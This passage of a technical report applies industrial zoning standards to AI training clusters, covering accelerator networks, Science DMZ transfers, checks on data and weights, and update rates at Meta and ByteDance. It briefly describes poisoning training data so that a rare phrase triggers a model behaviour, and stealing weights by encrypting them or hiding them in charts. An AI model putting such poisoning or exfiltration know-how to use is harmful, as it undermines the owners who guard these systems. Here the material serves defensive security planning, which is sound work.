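MRC does limit what an attacker can do with a stolen key, because it supports writing to another machine's memory but not reading from it. The attacker could use the key to corrupt the weights but not to copy them, unless the same card also accepts an older protocol that allows reads. Ultra Ethernet, by contrast, requires support for remote reads in the fuller of its two AI versions. According to Hoefler and colleagues, its designers included this requirement because storage systems need remote reads. An owner who doesn't run storage over the accelerator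 network might reasonably turn remote reads off.

### The cost of lost and delayed packets

Meta's 2024 network used RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE), which puts RDMA messages inside ordinary network packets. RoCE is designed for a network that delivers every packet in order. To avoid losses, a switch whose memory is filling up signals its neighbors to pause sending, a mechanism called *priority flow control*. The pauses can spread from switch to switch and delay traffic bound for other destinations.

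If a packet is lost anyway, standard RoCE resends that packet and everything the sender has sent since. Araujo and colleagues' delay measurements suggest a round trip of about 13 microseconds across their network. At 400 Gb/s, a sender transmits about 650 kilobytes in that time, or 160 packets of 4 kilobytes. If each loss wastes one round trip, the useful share of the link is roughly

(1 − p) / (1 − p + p × W)

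where *p* is the share of packets lost and *W* the number of packets sent during a round trip. If one packet in 10,000 is lost, the link keeps about 98% of its capacity. If one in 100 is lost, it keeps only about 38%. This leaves out the sender's own decision to slow down after a loss, so the real result could be worse.

The newer protocols handle packet loss much better. MetaRoCE, Meta's successor to RoCE, resends only the missing packet (Meta, 2026). In Meta's own test on 64 servers, it kept about 86% of its throughput when one packet in 100 was lost, but Meta gives no comparable figure for standard RoCE. MRC, MetaRoCE and Ultra Ethernet can all run without priority flow control. Turning it off also removes a security problem, because a faulty or hostile card that keeps sending pause requests can stall a large part of a network that uses it.

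A small fixed delay at each step adds little to the all-reduce in the earlier example. A ring of 1,024 accelerators needs 2,046 steps, so a device that added 10 microseconds to each would lengthen the all-reduce by about 20 milliseconds, less than 0.4% of its 5.6 seconds. The same delay matters more in an all-to-all, for which Gangidi and colleagues list a typical message size of 128 kilobytes. A 400 Gb/s card sends a message of that size in under three microseconds. The software can hide some of the delay by sending many messages at once, but probably not all of it.

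Irregular delays are worse because the accelerators wait for the last transfer. OpenAI says that a single training step can involve many millions of transfers. If a firewall delayed one in a million, nearly every step would include at least one late transfer. Busy firewalls tend to cause this kind of delay.

### One zone with many members

All this rules out a firewall inside the accelerator network, but ISA/IEC 62443 doesn't require one there, just as it doesn't require one inside a factory's production cell. Guo and Tomlinson place the high-speed networks between accelerators inside NIST's computing zone, which fits this reading. The analogy with a production cell therefore holds, although the zone is much larger than an industrial engineer would like.

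In such a large zone, an intruder on one server can contact thousands of others. Their cards still require a valid key, and the intruder can take over another server only through a flaw in its software. But one such flaw would probably work on every server in the cluster, because they all run the same software.

An intruder inside the job can also do damage using only permitted traffic. In the three-accelerator example, suppose B's first number starts as 504 instead of 4. The all-reduce completes without an error, and all three accelerators finish with 512 instead of 12. No rule about who may communicate would prevent this, because B is supposed to take part.

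Checks for faulty chips may already provide some protection against bad gradients. Guo and Tomlinson describe *silent data corruption*, in which a defective chip returns a wrong result without reporting a fault. Operators look for it with software checks and hardware tests. These might catch a careless attacker who sends wildly wrong numbers, but they are less likely to catch one who makes small changes over thousands of steps.

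### A zone for each job

Smaller zones would reduce the number of machines an intruder can reach, and the obvious choice is one zone per job. The scheduler already tracks which accelerators it has assigned to each job, so it could create a zone when the job starts and remove it when the job ends. In Meta's clusters, an accelerator typically works on only one job at a time, so the zones would not overlap.

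Wang and colleagues' results suggest that an owner could go further and list the permitted pairs within a job. They used the dimensions of several GPT-style models with up to a trillion weights to calculate the traffic for training them on as many as 3,072 GPUs. In their calculations, more than 99% of GPU pairs exchanged no data. A cluster of that size has about 4.7 million pairs, so fewer than 50,000 would need permission to communicate. They did not measure a running cluster, but Gangidi and colleagues also found that connections in Meta's production jobs were usually sparse and repetitive.

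Wang and colleagues used this result to propose a network designed to reduce cost rather than improve security. In the models they studied, traffic between servers ran only between accelerators in the same position, so the first accelerator in one server sent to the first in another but never to the second. They therefore gave each set of matching accelerators its own network and left out the switches that joined the sets, which cut the cost of the network by 38–77%. Although these networks are physically separate, they wouldn't confine an intruder who controls a server, because that server has an accelerator on every one of them.

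Mixture-of-experts models weaken the case for listing which pairs of GPUs may communicate. Wang and colleagues examined a model with 128 experts on 128 GPUs and found that every GPU exchanged data with all the others, so a list of permitted pairs would contain every pair. The job still needs no connection to other jobs, so a zone around the whole job would work as well as before.

In a very large job, a list of permitted peers may still be useful even for a mixture-of-experts model. Meta reported in 2024 that the largest group in any one collective operation stays in the hundreds, even when the job uses tens of thousands of GPUs (Gangidi et al.). If an accelerator needed to reach 255 others out of 16,384, the list would still exclude more than 98% of the cluster. Newer models may use larger groups.

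Keeping the lists correct would take some work. When a server fails, the scheduler substitutes another and would have to update the list before the job could resume. The list would also have to allow both rings and trees (in which accelerators pass partial sums up through branches), because the communication software may switch between them depending on message size. An error in the list would stop the job, and an hour's stoppage costs $32,000 at the invented site in the zone plan. A single job uses that site's whole cluster, so only a list of pairs would help there, not a zone for each job.

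The accelerators inside a server exchange data over a separate local network, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, so controls on the network cards cannot divide them into zones. In newer systems, this local network covers a whole rack. In Wang and colleagues' GPT examples, more than 75% of all the data stayed on these local networks. For an owner who relies on network cards or switches, the smallest practical zone is therefore a server, or a rack if the local network covers one.

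### Controls inside the accelerator network

At least four existing technologies can enforce a zone around a job. They mostly control which devices can communicate and don't check whether the data are harmful.

| Control | Who chooses the members | What enforces the boundary | Main cost | Inspects content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand partition keys | Subnet manager | Receiving cards, and switches if configured | Very little, since packets already have a field for the key | No |
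| Virtual networks | Network administrators | Switches or network cards | 4 to about 50 extra bytes per packet | No |
| Policy on the network card | Administrators of the cards | The card's own processor or circuits | More expensive cards, more power, many rule sets to maintain | Mostly headers |
| Ultra Ethernet secure domains | Key manager | Network cards that hold the key | 28 to 32 extra bytes per packet, encryption hardware, key changes | No |

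#### InfiniBand partition keys

InfiniBand is a network technology that competes with Ethernet in AI clusters. A central program, the *subnet manager*, assigns each network card to one or more partitions. Every packet carries the number of its partition, and the receiving card drops packets from partitions it doesn't belong to. The manager can also make a card a limited member of a partition, able to communicate with full members but not with other limited ones. This would suit shared storage, because jobs with limited membership could reach a storage server that is a full member but not each other.

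A partition key travels unencrypted, so it is not secret like a password, and a network card altered by an intruder could send packets with a different key. If the switches also check keys, the first switch rejects packets with a false one. An intruder who takes over the subnet manager can change every partition's membership, much as the intruders at the Polish wind farms could change the firewall rules.

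#### Virtual networks

A virtual network lets groups of machines share equipment as if each group had its own network. Broadcom (2026), which makes chips for switches and network cards, lists two common types, VLAN and VXLAN, for keeping tenants apart. A VLAN adds a 4-byte tag to each packet and allows about 4,000 groups. VXLAN wraps each packet in another one, which adds about 50 bytes and allows about 16 million groups. For a packet with 4 kilobytes of data, the bytes VXLAN adds take up a little more than 1% of the link's capacity.

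Switches can enforce these groups without trusting the servers, which is an advantage if the servers run customers' code. But the switches don't encrypt the traffic, so an intruder who gets into one can read and redirect it. Multiplane designs have many more switch ports to configure. A server with four cards of eight ports each has 32 connections, and a mistake in configuring any of them could leave a gap in the boundary.

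#### Policy on the network card

The network card is a natural place for a firewall rule because all RDMA traffic passes through it. Meta argues for moving decisions into the card for performance, but the argument also applies to security because the card tracks which transfer each packet belongs to, while a switch handles each packet separately. A card could permit connections only within the job, or refuse remote reads while allowing writes. Some cards have their own processor and operating system, so administrators can set the rules from outside the server.

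This protects the rest of the cluster only if the server can't change the card's rules. Guo and Tomlinson include network cards among the components whose firmware runs beneath the operating system and remains after the system is reinstalled. An intruder who replaced the card's firmware could remove the rules and stay hidden. In the zone plan for the invented site, the cards would be administered from the hardware control zone, and the servers would not be allowed to update their own cards.

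#### Secure domains

Ultra Ethernet offers the strongest boundary of the four. Members of a *secure domain* share a secret key, which their network cards use to encrypt packets and prove that each packet comes from a member. A management program distributes the key, changes it and removes members. A domain can cover one job or several. The switches don't have the key, so an intruder in a switch can delay or drop packets but can't read the data or forge a valid packet. Hoefler and colleagues call this a zero trust design.

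Encryption adds 28 to 32 bytes to each packet, less than 1% of a packet with 4 kilobytes of data. It also needs circuits that can keep up with the link. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC* says the designers intend advanced network cards to do the encryption in hardware. Each key can safely encrypt only a limited number of packets, which Hoefler and colleagues put at between about 134 million and 24 billion, depending on the threat. A card sending 4-kilobyte packets at 400 Gb/s would reach that limit in about 11 seconds to 33 minutes, so the standard lets cards derive new keys automatically from the shared one.

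The shared key is also the main weakness. An intruder who extracts it from one card can read the whole domain's traffic and impersonate other members, because the cards derive their individual keys from it. Giving each job its own domain limits the damage to that job. The standard doesn't protect data once they reach a server's memory, and protecting them there requires confidential computing or something similar. The SL5 draft standard addresses further questions about protecting links between sites.

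Ultra Ethernet packets also contain a job number, which the receiver uses to decide whether the sender may write to its memory. This comes close to a built-in zone for each job. Hoefler and colleagues note that a trusted authority must assign the numbers, and that preventing tampering in transit requires the encryption. The encryption is optional, so a cluster that uses Ultra Ethernet doesn't necessarily have secure domains.

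It is hard to tell how many operators use Ultra Ethernet's secure domains. The specification is recent, and its latest version, from July 2026, mostly contains corrections and clarifications, according to the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026). Araujo and colleagues' list of features that MRC shares with Ultra Ethernet includes spreading packets over many paths, but not secure domains.

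#### Choosing and monitoring the controls

Whether to encrypt traffic depends mainly on who uses the cluster. A company that rents accelerators to competing customers has good reason to encrypt, since its customers may not trust the network or each other. A company that owns the whole cluster and runs one job could start with switch rules and locked network cards. These would keep an unlisted machine off the network, which meets most of the restricted data flow requirement in 62443.

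Either company would still need to watch for misuse by permitted members. Guo and Tomlinson recommend monitoring the patterns of communication between processes, which suits training traffic because it repeats regularly. In the earlier ring, each accelerator should send about 280 GB to the same neighbor in every step. If one of them opens a connection to a third machine, the network card can report it without reading the contents of any packet. This monitoring would be less reliable for a mixture-of-experts model, where every accelerator exchanges data with many others and the amounts vary with the text.

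## Bulk data transfers and the Science DMZ

An AI data center exchanges far less data with the outside world than its accelerators exchange with each other. The hypothetical site in the zone plan takes in up to 10 TB of training data a day, an average of less than 1 Gb/s, which is within a single firewall's rated capacity. But research laboratories transferring data at similar rates found that a firewall can slow a long-distance transfer to a small fraction of the link's speed, even when the firewall's rated capacity should be ample.

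The Science DMZ is a part of the network at the edge of a site where large transfers bypass the office firewall. ESnet, the US Department of Energy's research network, introduced it in 2010, according to *Benchmarking NetBASILISK* (Guhit, Colone and colleagues, 2021). The main account is *The Science DMZ* (Dart, Rotman and colleagues, 2013), which reports results from universities and laboratories. By 2013, the US National Science Foundation had funded about 20 installations.

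The Science DMZ design is still in use. *Globus Service Enhancements for Exascale Applications and Facilities* (2025) describes transfer servers that typically sit outside any corporate firewall, and *Performance Evaluation of RED-ONION* (2026) describes the same arrangement in a study of links between research facilities and a computing center. AI companies move data on a similar scale. According to *End-to-End Data Movement* (Fang, Stitt and colleagues, 2025), a cluster of 1,024 GPUs usually comes with about 2 petabytes of storage, which the owner has to fill before training can start. Filling it takes almost two days at a full 100 Gb/s.

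### How a little packet loss slows a transfer

Most large transfers use TCP, the protocol that also carries email and web pages. A TCP sender can have only a limited amount of data, called its *window*, that the receiver has not yet confirmed. Traditional versions of TCP treat a lost packet as a sign of congestion, so the sender shrinks its window sharply and then enlarges it a little with each round trip. Recovery therefore takes longer over long distances.

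Dart and colleagues use a formula that Mathis and others published in 1997 for the highest rate a TCP connection can reach:

rate ≤ (MSS / RTT) × (1 / √p)

Here *MSS* is the segment size (the data in one packet), *RTT* is the round-trip time and *p* is the share of packets lost. Doubling the distance halves the rate. Doubling the rate over the same distance requires cutting the loss to a quarter of its previous level.

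In 2012, a failing ESnet router card dropped one packet in 22,000. A connection through that card with a round-trip time of 50 milliseconds and 1,460 bytes (11,680 bits) of data per packet would have a throughput limit of 11,680 / 0.05 × √22,000, or about 35 Mb/s. At that rate, a 2 TB set of model weights would take more than five days to transfer, compared with 27 minutes on a clean 10 Gb/s link. Packets of about 9,000 bytes would raise the limit to roughly 210 Mb/s, still 2% of the link's capacity. Filling the link with the smaller packets would require a loss rate below one packet in 1.8 billion.

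The same loss does much less harm over a short distance. With a round trip of one millisecond, the limit is 1.7 Gb/s.

Faults like this are hard to notice. At full speed the card lost only 37 packets a second, and the router's error monitoring did not report them. ESnet found the problem with a separate tool that sends test packets and counts how many arrive.

### Speeds before and after

Many firewalls combine several slow processors to reach their rated speed. This design works well for an office with thousands of small connections, but it can drop packets from a large transfer, which is a single connection that arrives in bursts. Dart and colleagues give the example of a transfer that averages 200 Mb/s from a server with a 1 Gb/s network card. The server sends the data in short bursts at close to 1 Gb/s, with pauses between them. If a burst arrives faster than one processor can handle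 and the firewall has too little memory to hold it, the firewall drops the excess.

Their paper describes four repairs. The table converts their figures to megabits per second where possible.

| Site | Cause of the slow transfers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn State, with Virginia Tech | A firewall setting that altered TCP headers | About 50 Mb/s | About 250 Mb/s in, 600 Mb/s out |
| NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency | An FTP server behind an old firewall | 8–16 Mb/s | About 3,160 Mb/s |
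| Oak Ridge and NERSC, two supercomputer centers | No dedicated transfer servers | Under about 9 Mb/s for one researcher | 1,600 Mb/s |
| University of Colorado | A switch that dropped packets under load | Not given | Nearly the full speed of the link |

The Penn State case is the clearest example of a firewall slowing data transfers. A feature that checked the sequence of packets also changed the header field for the window size, which kept the window at 64 kilobytes. A sender could therefore deliver only 64 kilobytes per 10-millisecond round trip, or about 52 Mb/s, almost exactly what the users saw. Filling the 1 Gb/s link would have required a window of 1.25 megabytes. Staff turned the feature off and kept the firewall.

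NOAA's improvement was much larger but is harder to interpret. The agency wanted to bring 170 TB of weather data back to Colorado, which would have taken about three to five years at the old speed and five days at the new one. But the team also replaced the server and transfer software when it bypassed the firewall, so the firewall's share of the delay is unknown.

None of the four cases clearly shows a firewall dropping packets, the problem the paper emphasizes most. Engineers found no packet loss at Penn State, and in Colorado the fault was in a switch. Packet loss at firewalls is still a plausible explanation for slow transfers, and other sites have found that security equipment slowed theirs. *Analyzing the HCP Datasets using GPUs* (2019) describes a university that traced its next bottleneck to an intrusion prevention system, which inspects traffic and blocks suspected attacks. But even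 over the university's Science DMZ, servers with 40 Gb/s connections transferred data at only slightly more than 1 Gb/s, apparently because of limits at the other end.

### Congestion control that tolerates loss

TCP has improved since 2013. In 2016 Google released BBR, which estimates the speed of the slowest link on the route and spaces its packets to match, so it does not treat packet loss as a sign of congestion. On a test link with 1% loss and 100 milliseconds of latency, Google reported that speed rose from 3 to 9,150 Mb/s, according to ESnet (2016). ESnet's own early tests showed speeds 10 to 100 times higher on some international routes and no improvement on others.

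Splitting a transfer over several connections also helps, because a lost packet then slows only one of them. *Exploring the BBRv2 Congestion Control Algorithm for use on Data Transfer Nodes* (Tierney, Dart et al., 2021) compared the second version of BBR with CUBIC, a widely used method that slows down after a loss. When one packet in 100,000 was lost, a single CUBIC connection slowed considerably, but 16 CUBIC connections together were about as fast as 16 BBRv2 connections. BBRv2 was clearly faster when the loss rate was ten or a hundred times higher.

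CUBIC can still fail to fill a very fast link. In *Evaluation of TCP Congestion Control for Public High-Performance Wide-Area Networks*, Sarpkaya, Francini and colleagues (2026) reserved an 80 Gb/s circuit on a research network. Ten connections using the first version of BBR could sustain that speed, but ten using CUBIC could not. On slower circuits, some packets were still lost even though the team had reserved the bandwidth and carefully tuned the servers.

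Fang and colleagues disagree that the choice of congestion control algorithm matters much. On a 100 Gb/s link between Switzerland and California, they measured the same speeds with CUBIC and BBR. In 2018 their software moved a petabyte over a 5,000-mile loop in 29 hours using CUBIC, at 96% of the available bandwidth. They argue that well-run research networks lose almost no packets and that slow storage and badly matched servers cause most delays. The lead author works for Zettar, which sells the transfer software, so he has an interest in this conclusion.

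They cite one lost packet in 22,000 as typical of a good network, but Dart and colleagues reported that rate for the broken ESnet card. The speed of Zettar's transfers suggests that its own routes lost far fewer packets. The two groups may disagree less than it seems, because Dart and colleagues also assumed that the long-distance network was in good order and looked for faults near its ends.

BBR makes it more practical to keep a firewall that occasionally drops a packet, especially at the invented site's modest average of 1 Gb/s. It would not have helped at Penn State, because a small receive window limits every version of TCP. ESnet advises in *BBR TCP* that BBR reduces the effect of packet loss but does not replace good network design, and does not recommend the first version on networks that also carry other TCP traffic, because BBR can take more than its fair share of the link.

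### Inside a Science DMZ

The main component of a Science DMZ is the *data transfer node*, a server used only for moving large files. It runs no email or office software, so there are fewer programs to attack. Engineers connect it close to the router that links the site to the outside network. Transfers pass through only a few devices, so staff have fewer places to look when one slows down.

The switch or router in front of the node applies an *access list*, which permits packets based on their addresses and port numbers. This replaces a *stateful firewall*, which tracks each connection and may inspect its contents. Dart and colleagues argue that a firewall adds "very little value" here, because firewall administrators usually permit a transfer program by entering the same addresses and port numbers that an access list would use. Few of them set up detailed inspection of the program's traffic.

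At Argonne National Laboratory, for example, the eight transfer nodes accept connections only on the ports that the Globus transfer service uses, and accept control commands only from Globus's own addresses, according to *HACC Cosmological Simulations* (2019). These rules block outsiders, but an intruder who took over the Globus service could send commands from a permitted address.

Dart and colleagues therefore also recommend an intrusion detection system, which watches for signs of an attack. In one version they describe, the system examines only the start of each connection and lets the rest bypass it. This saves capacity but misses anything harmful that an approved sender transmits later. The University of Michigan's NetBASILISK project set out to add more security tools to the Science DMZ, so some network engineers evidently wanted more protection than the original design provided.

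The last component is a server that monitors the network continuously. It runs perfSONAR, a set of free testing tools, to check for packet loss and periodically measure the speed to other sites. Without these measurements, users often don't know what speed to expect and may put up with a fault for months. perfSONAR normally publishes its results, which an AI company would probably want to keep private.

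### The second copy

Like a Science DMZ, an industrial DMZ lets outsiders exchange data with a site, but it keeps them further from the systems inside by using jump hosts and servers that hold copies of the plant's data. A Science DMZ's data transfer node is also an endpoint for outside connections, but it differs mainly in what it can reach.

In the supercomputer version of the Science DMZ, the transfer nodes connect directly to the parallel file system, so the supercomputer can use a file as soon as it arrives. Dart and colleagues count avoiding a second copy as an advantage. An industrial DMZ requires the second copy because it gives the owner a chance to stop a file before it reaches the plant.

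This shortcut is risky in an AI data center because most such file systems trust the servers connected to them, according to NIST's supercomputer guide. An intruder who took over a transfer node would control one of those trusted servers and could copy or alter any checkpoints the file system held.

An owner can combine the two designs because packet loss matters mainly over long distances. Dart and colleagues let people on campus reach the transfer nodes through the ordinary firewall, since TCP recovers quickly on such a short route. If the round trip takes a tenth of a millisecond and one packet in 22,000 is lost, the Mathis formula gives a limit of about 17 Gb/s. The owner could therefore receive files over a long route protected only by access lists, store them on the transfer node's own disks, and put a firewall between that node and the internal storage. The firewall would still need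 enough capacity for the bursts.

### Checking training data after it arrives

At the invented site, training data would arrive on disks in the transfer zone, and a separate server would check each file before the computing side could fetch it. The server would first compare *hashes*. A hash is a short value calculated from the whole file, and in practice any change to the file changes it. The supplier should also attach a *digital signature*, which shows that the holder of a secret key approved that hash. Without one, an attacker who altered the file on the way could replace the hash as well. After these checks, the server can scan for malware and reject files in the wrong format.

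| | Inspecting packets in flight | Checking files at rest |
|---|---|---|
| What the device can see | Pieces of a file as they pass | The whole file |
| Time for a decision | A tiny fraction of a second | Minutes or hours |
| Encrypted transfers | Contents hidden unless the device decrypts them | Contents readable once the transfer software decrypts them |
| Attacks on the transfer software | Can block some of them | Too late, because the software has already received the data |
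| Main cost | Slower long-distance transfers | Extra disks and some delay |

Checking files at rest seems better for training data, which rarely has to arrive within seconds. Encryption is another reason to do so, because a firewall would have to decrypt a transfer to read its contents, then encrypt it again. All of Zettar's published tests used encryption. The access list still has to stay, to protect the transfer node from outsiders. The server that scans the files needs isolation too, because a malicious file may exploit a flaw in the scanner.

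The delay depends on how the owner organizes the work. Fang and colleagues give two formulas for moving an amount of data *D* through three stages with speeds *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃. If each stage waits for the one before it to finish, the total time is

D × (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + 1/r₃)

If the stages overlap, the total time is *D* divided by the slowest of the three speeds, plus a short time to start and finish. This formula is used for reading, sending and writing data, but it works equally well for receiving, checking and copying files.

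Suppose each stage at the invented site runs at 10 Gb/s. A 10 TB delivery takes 2.2 hours per stage, or 6.7 hours if the stages run one after another. If the scanner starts on the first file while the second is still arriving, the whole process takes little more than 2.2 hours. A check that needs the complete dataset, such as a search for repeated documents, still has to wait for the last file.

### Checkpoints on the way out

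Slow transfers matter much less for data leaving the site. The invented site sends out 2 TB of weights once a week, which requires an average of only 26 Mb/s. Even the badly impaired connection in the earlier example could manage that. An owner therefore has little reason to remove a firewall from this route to gain speed, and a faster route out would mostly help someone stealing data. Companies that train one model across several data centers have a harder problem, because those sites must exchange data constantly.

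NIST's 2026 draft recommends something close to a transfer node with industrial restrictions. Guo and Tomlinson describe these nodes as secure gateways between outside storage and the fast storage inside, and consider it essential to monitor and log them. They suggest rate limits at some high-security sites but give no figures. The SL5 draft standard goes further, requiring staging and hard caps on outgoing data.

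Owners also have to decide whether a gateway enforces its limit by dropping packets that exceed the permitted rate or by holding them in a queue and releasing them steadily. Sarpkaya and colleagues tested both methods on circuits that discarded everything above 20 Gb/s. With fast forwarding software but no queue, retransmitted packets added as much as 15% to the load on average. With the queue, they added no more than 0.15%, and transfers using the first version of BBR reliably finished close to the ideal time. For a security limit, the queue should be in the gateway, because an intruder could turn off any limit set on the sending server.

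Checks can be stricter for outgoing files because the owner knows which files should leave. The transfer zone can refuse any file whose hash is not on an approved list, even if it can't read the contents. This applies the deny-by-default rule of 62443 to files instead of network connections. At the invented site, the weights are encrypted before they leave model storage, so staff have to check the contents in model storage. The transfer zone can then confirm only that the encrypted file is the one they approved.

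### Poisoned data and encrypted theft

Neither kind of inspection reliably detects poisoned training data. An attacker might publish thousands of documents that teach a model to respond in a particular way to a rare phrase. Each document can be harmless text in a valid format, and an honest supplier who collects them will sign them with the rest of the data. Guo and Tomlinson report that in 2024 a criminal group called NullBulge poisoned code repositories on Hugging Face and GitHub. A hash check would confirm only that a download matched the copy on the site.

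Guo and Tomlinson want operators to keep records that trace data from its arrival to its influence on the model's weights. These records would help an owner find out which models had used a poisoned source. They would not reveal the poisoning itself, and an owner who discovered it late might have to retrain the model.

A thief can defeat content inspection by encrypting the stolen weights, since encrypted data look random and legitimate exports are often encrypted too. A firewall can still record how much data left and where it went. A list of approved file hashes would stop the file unless the thief could add an entry to the list or swap the file before staff calculated its hash. A patient thief could also hide small pieces of the weights in the charts that researchers download, so the zone plan limits how much data can leave that way.

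None of these checks covers a person carrying hard drives. Fang and colleagues cite a June 2025 Wall Street Journal report that four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with AI training data in four suitcases. Zone borders under ISA/IEC 62443 also apply to people and equipment, so an owner would have to control the removal of drives as well as the network links.

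## Software updates in Meta's AI clusters

A conduit table is useful only while it matches the network. It may stay accurate for years in a factory, but engineers change the software in an AI cluster every day, which could make industrial zoning impractical there. Meta and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, have published enough about their updates to test this objection.

### Patches in a plant

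Industrial components typically last 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office equipment, according to NIST. The owner of an industrial system has to plan an outage for an update days or weeks ahead, and both the vendor and the owner test the update before anyone installs it. Some plants must also revalidate the system afterwards. Restarting a device, the usual remedy in an office, may be unacceptable because the process can't stop.

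IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2015), Part 2-3 of the 62443 series, covers patches. It explains that most organizations install them during routine maintenance outages, which may come quarterly, yearly or less often. Some critical systems have no outages, so they can never receive a patch that requires one. The guidance is still current in some places, and Standards Australia's *Security for industrial automation and control systems, Part 2.3* (2025) adopted the 2015 text unchanged.

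A patch can pass through up to 11 states under this guidance. The supplier tests the patch with its own product and approves or rejects it. The owner then tests it on a system that resembles the real one, authorizes it and schedules the installation. Staff back up the system before and after installation, test again and document the change. They also record the version on every device and update that record at least quarterly.

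An owner may delay a patch if the cost of installing it outweighs the risk it removes, especially if another control reduces that risk. IEC's example is switching off the vulnerable feature. *Importance and Challenges of OT Patching in Line with ISA/IEC 62443-2-3* (Musbah, 2024) suggests "virtual patching", in which an intrusion prevention system blocks attempts to exploit the flaw until staff can install the real patch.

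### Meta's maintenance trains

Meta (2024) described how it maintained dozens of AI clusters, which ran thousands of training jobs a day for hundreds of teams. Its engineers updated more than 50 components through more than 30 kinds of maintenance operation. Thousands of tasks a day disrupted AI servers. A program called OpsPlanner scheduled the work and handled a million operations a day, although Meta does not say how many of these were on AI clusters.

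Meta installs most updates through a process called a *maintenance train*. The process takes a small group of servers, called a maintenance domain, out of production, installs every update that is due, and returns the group to service before moving on to the next. Meta guarantees that all capacity except one domain stays available and that the train reaches every server within a set time. It does not publish that time or the size of a domain.

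In a hypothetical cluster of 2,000 servers, with 40 servers per domain and four hours per stop, the train makes 50 stops and needs 200 hours, a little over eight days. With 100 servers per domain, it makes 20 stops and finishes in 80 hours, but 100 servers are idle at a time instead of 40. A job that spans most of the cluster may have to restart at every stop, so larger domains interrupt such jobs less often. Meta chose the domain size together with its AI teams because interruptions disrupt their work so much.

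While a train is running, servers in the same cluster have different versions of some software. This is normal in an ordinary data center but awkward in AI training, where jobs depend closely on the hardware. Meta therefore treats the software as two layers. The upper layer is the job's *container*, a package that holds a program and the libraries it needs, including NVIDIA's CUDA library. Every server in a job runs the same version of this layer, and engineers can restart it easily. The lower layer takes hours to install or requires a reboot, so the trains update it gradually. Engineers test that its old and new versions are compatible so that one job can run across both.

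Some upgrades don't allow servers to run a mixture of versions. For example, a new version of CUDA may need a new driver on every server. OpsPlanner can keep a server out of service until it has the required upgrade. It also stops a train when too many servers are out of service. Urgent fixes can go out on emergency trains.

Meta tests updates, plans its outages and releases changes in phases, as part 2-3 recommends. The main difference from industrial practice is that only a small part of the cluster has to stop at any one time, so Meta doesn't need to wait for an annual shutdown.

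### Rates of change

ByteDance's figures are newer and more precise. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 778,135 training jobs over three months, or about 8,500 a day. Engineers interrupted jobs 9,582 times to change code or data, roughly 105 times a day. One job on 1,000 GPUs started 28 times in 10 days because of both faults and deliberate changes.

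ByteDance stops a job immediately for an urgent fix. Other changes wait for the next failure, when the job has to restart anyway. If no failure occurs within about 24 hours, the system applies them. The servers keep their existing environment during these updates, and a database records every modification.

Firmware changes more slowly. *From ASIC to Fleet* (Gupta, Duyck and colleagues, 2026) describes a network card that Meta designed for its general-purpose servers. New firmware for the card takes about two weeks to test and under four weeks to install across the fleet, compared with about 60 days when Meta could not yet update each card separately. With its earlier cards, Meta depended on vendors much as a factory does, and one vendor took 52 weeks to fix a serious fault.

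| What changes | How often or how fast |
|---|---|
| Industrial components | Replaced after 10 to 15 years or more |
| Industrial software | Patched quarterly, yearly or less often |
| Firmware of Meta's own network card | Under four weeks to install across the fleet, after two weeks of tests |
| Driver of the same card | Days, for critical fixes |
| Training code at ByteDance | Immediately if urgent, otherwise within about a day |
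| Set of running jobs at ByteDance | About 8,500 new jobs a day |

The objection is therefore right about speed, because the upper layers of an AI cluster change hundreds of times faster than a plant's software, although the firmware beneath them does not.

### Three practices that depend on slow change

Many industrial owners build an allowlist by recording traffic with a monitoring tool for a few weeks, then permitting every flow that looks legitimate to the staff who review it. This works in a plant because the traffic changes little from month to month. In an AI cluster, a new library may open connections that did not appear in the recording, and a deny-by-default policy will block them. An engineer under pressure to restart an expensive job may then permit far more traffic than the job needs. In either setting, if an intruder is already active during the recording, the intruder's traffic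 can also end up on the allowlist.

Firewall rules cause a different problem because they usually identify a machine by its network address. In a plant, a controller may keep the same address for a decade. ByteDance, by contrast, keeps spare servers ready to replace ones that fail during a job. If the spare has a new address, the firewall blocks it. If it takes over the failed server's address, the rules still work, but they also admit any other machine that obtains that address.

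The third problem concerns the yearly review of the risk assessment. Guo and Tomlinson argue that audits of a system at a single point in time do not suit AI systems, whose models and data keep changing, and call for automated real-time logging. They also note that organizations often adopt AI tools before anyone has developed security procedures for them. A tool adopted a week after the review could run for almost a year before anyone assesses it.

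Most changes, however, would not alter the assessment. Restarting a job with faster code leaves the same weights in the same zone with the same connections. The owner needs a new assessment when a change adds a connection, moves valuable data to another zone or gives someone new privileges. It would make sense to start the review when one of these changes happens and keep the yearly meeting to catch anything missed.

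### How many rules go stale in a month

The hypothetical site in the zone plan has 2,000 servers with 16,000 accelerators. Wan and colleagues cite Meta's experience of hardware failures interrupting a training job of this size about every 2.78 hours. At that rate, training at the site could be interrupted about 259 times in a 30-day month (720 hours / 2.78 hours).

Only some failures require replacing a server. In ByteDance's largest jobs, removing a machine as soon as automatic checks flagged it resolved 32.52% of failures. If the same share applies here and each case involves one server, the site replaces about 84 servers a month, or 4.2% of its servers.

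Each training server needs four network connections across its zone's boundary, one each to management, the transfer zone for training data, model storage and monitoring. The number of stale rules depends on what the rules refer to.

| What each rule names | Rules in force | Stale after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| A zone | 4 | 0 |
| A server's address | 8,000 | About 340 |
| A job, at ByteDance's rate | 4 for each running job | About 1 million |

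If nobody corrected the list for a year and servers failed at random, (1 − 0.042)¹², or about 60%, of the 8,000 address rules would still be accurate, and about 3,200 would be wrong. The last row describes a large shared cluster, because the invented site runs only one job. It assumes that jobs finish within the month.

Each replacement causes two errors. The new server lacks the permissions it needs, which staff notice quickly because the job won't start. The old server keeps permissions it should have lost, which staff may not notice because nothing stops working. The second error is more dangerous, particularly if the old server goes to another team or customer.

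These estimates are rough because ByteDance's share comes from a mix of hardware and software failures, while Meta's interval counts hardware failures, which probably require a new server more often. Even if the estimates were off by a factor of three, the zone rules would be unaffected and the job rules would still be far more than people could maintain by hand. Fast change is therefore a good argument against writing rules for individual machines or jobs, but it does little to weaken the case for drawing zones.

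### Rules generated from job descriptions

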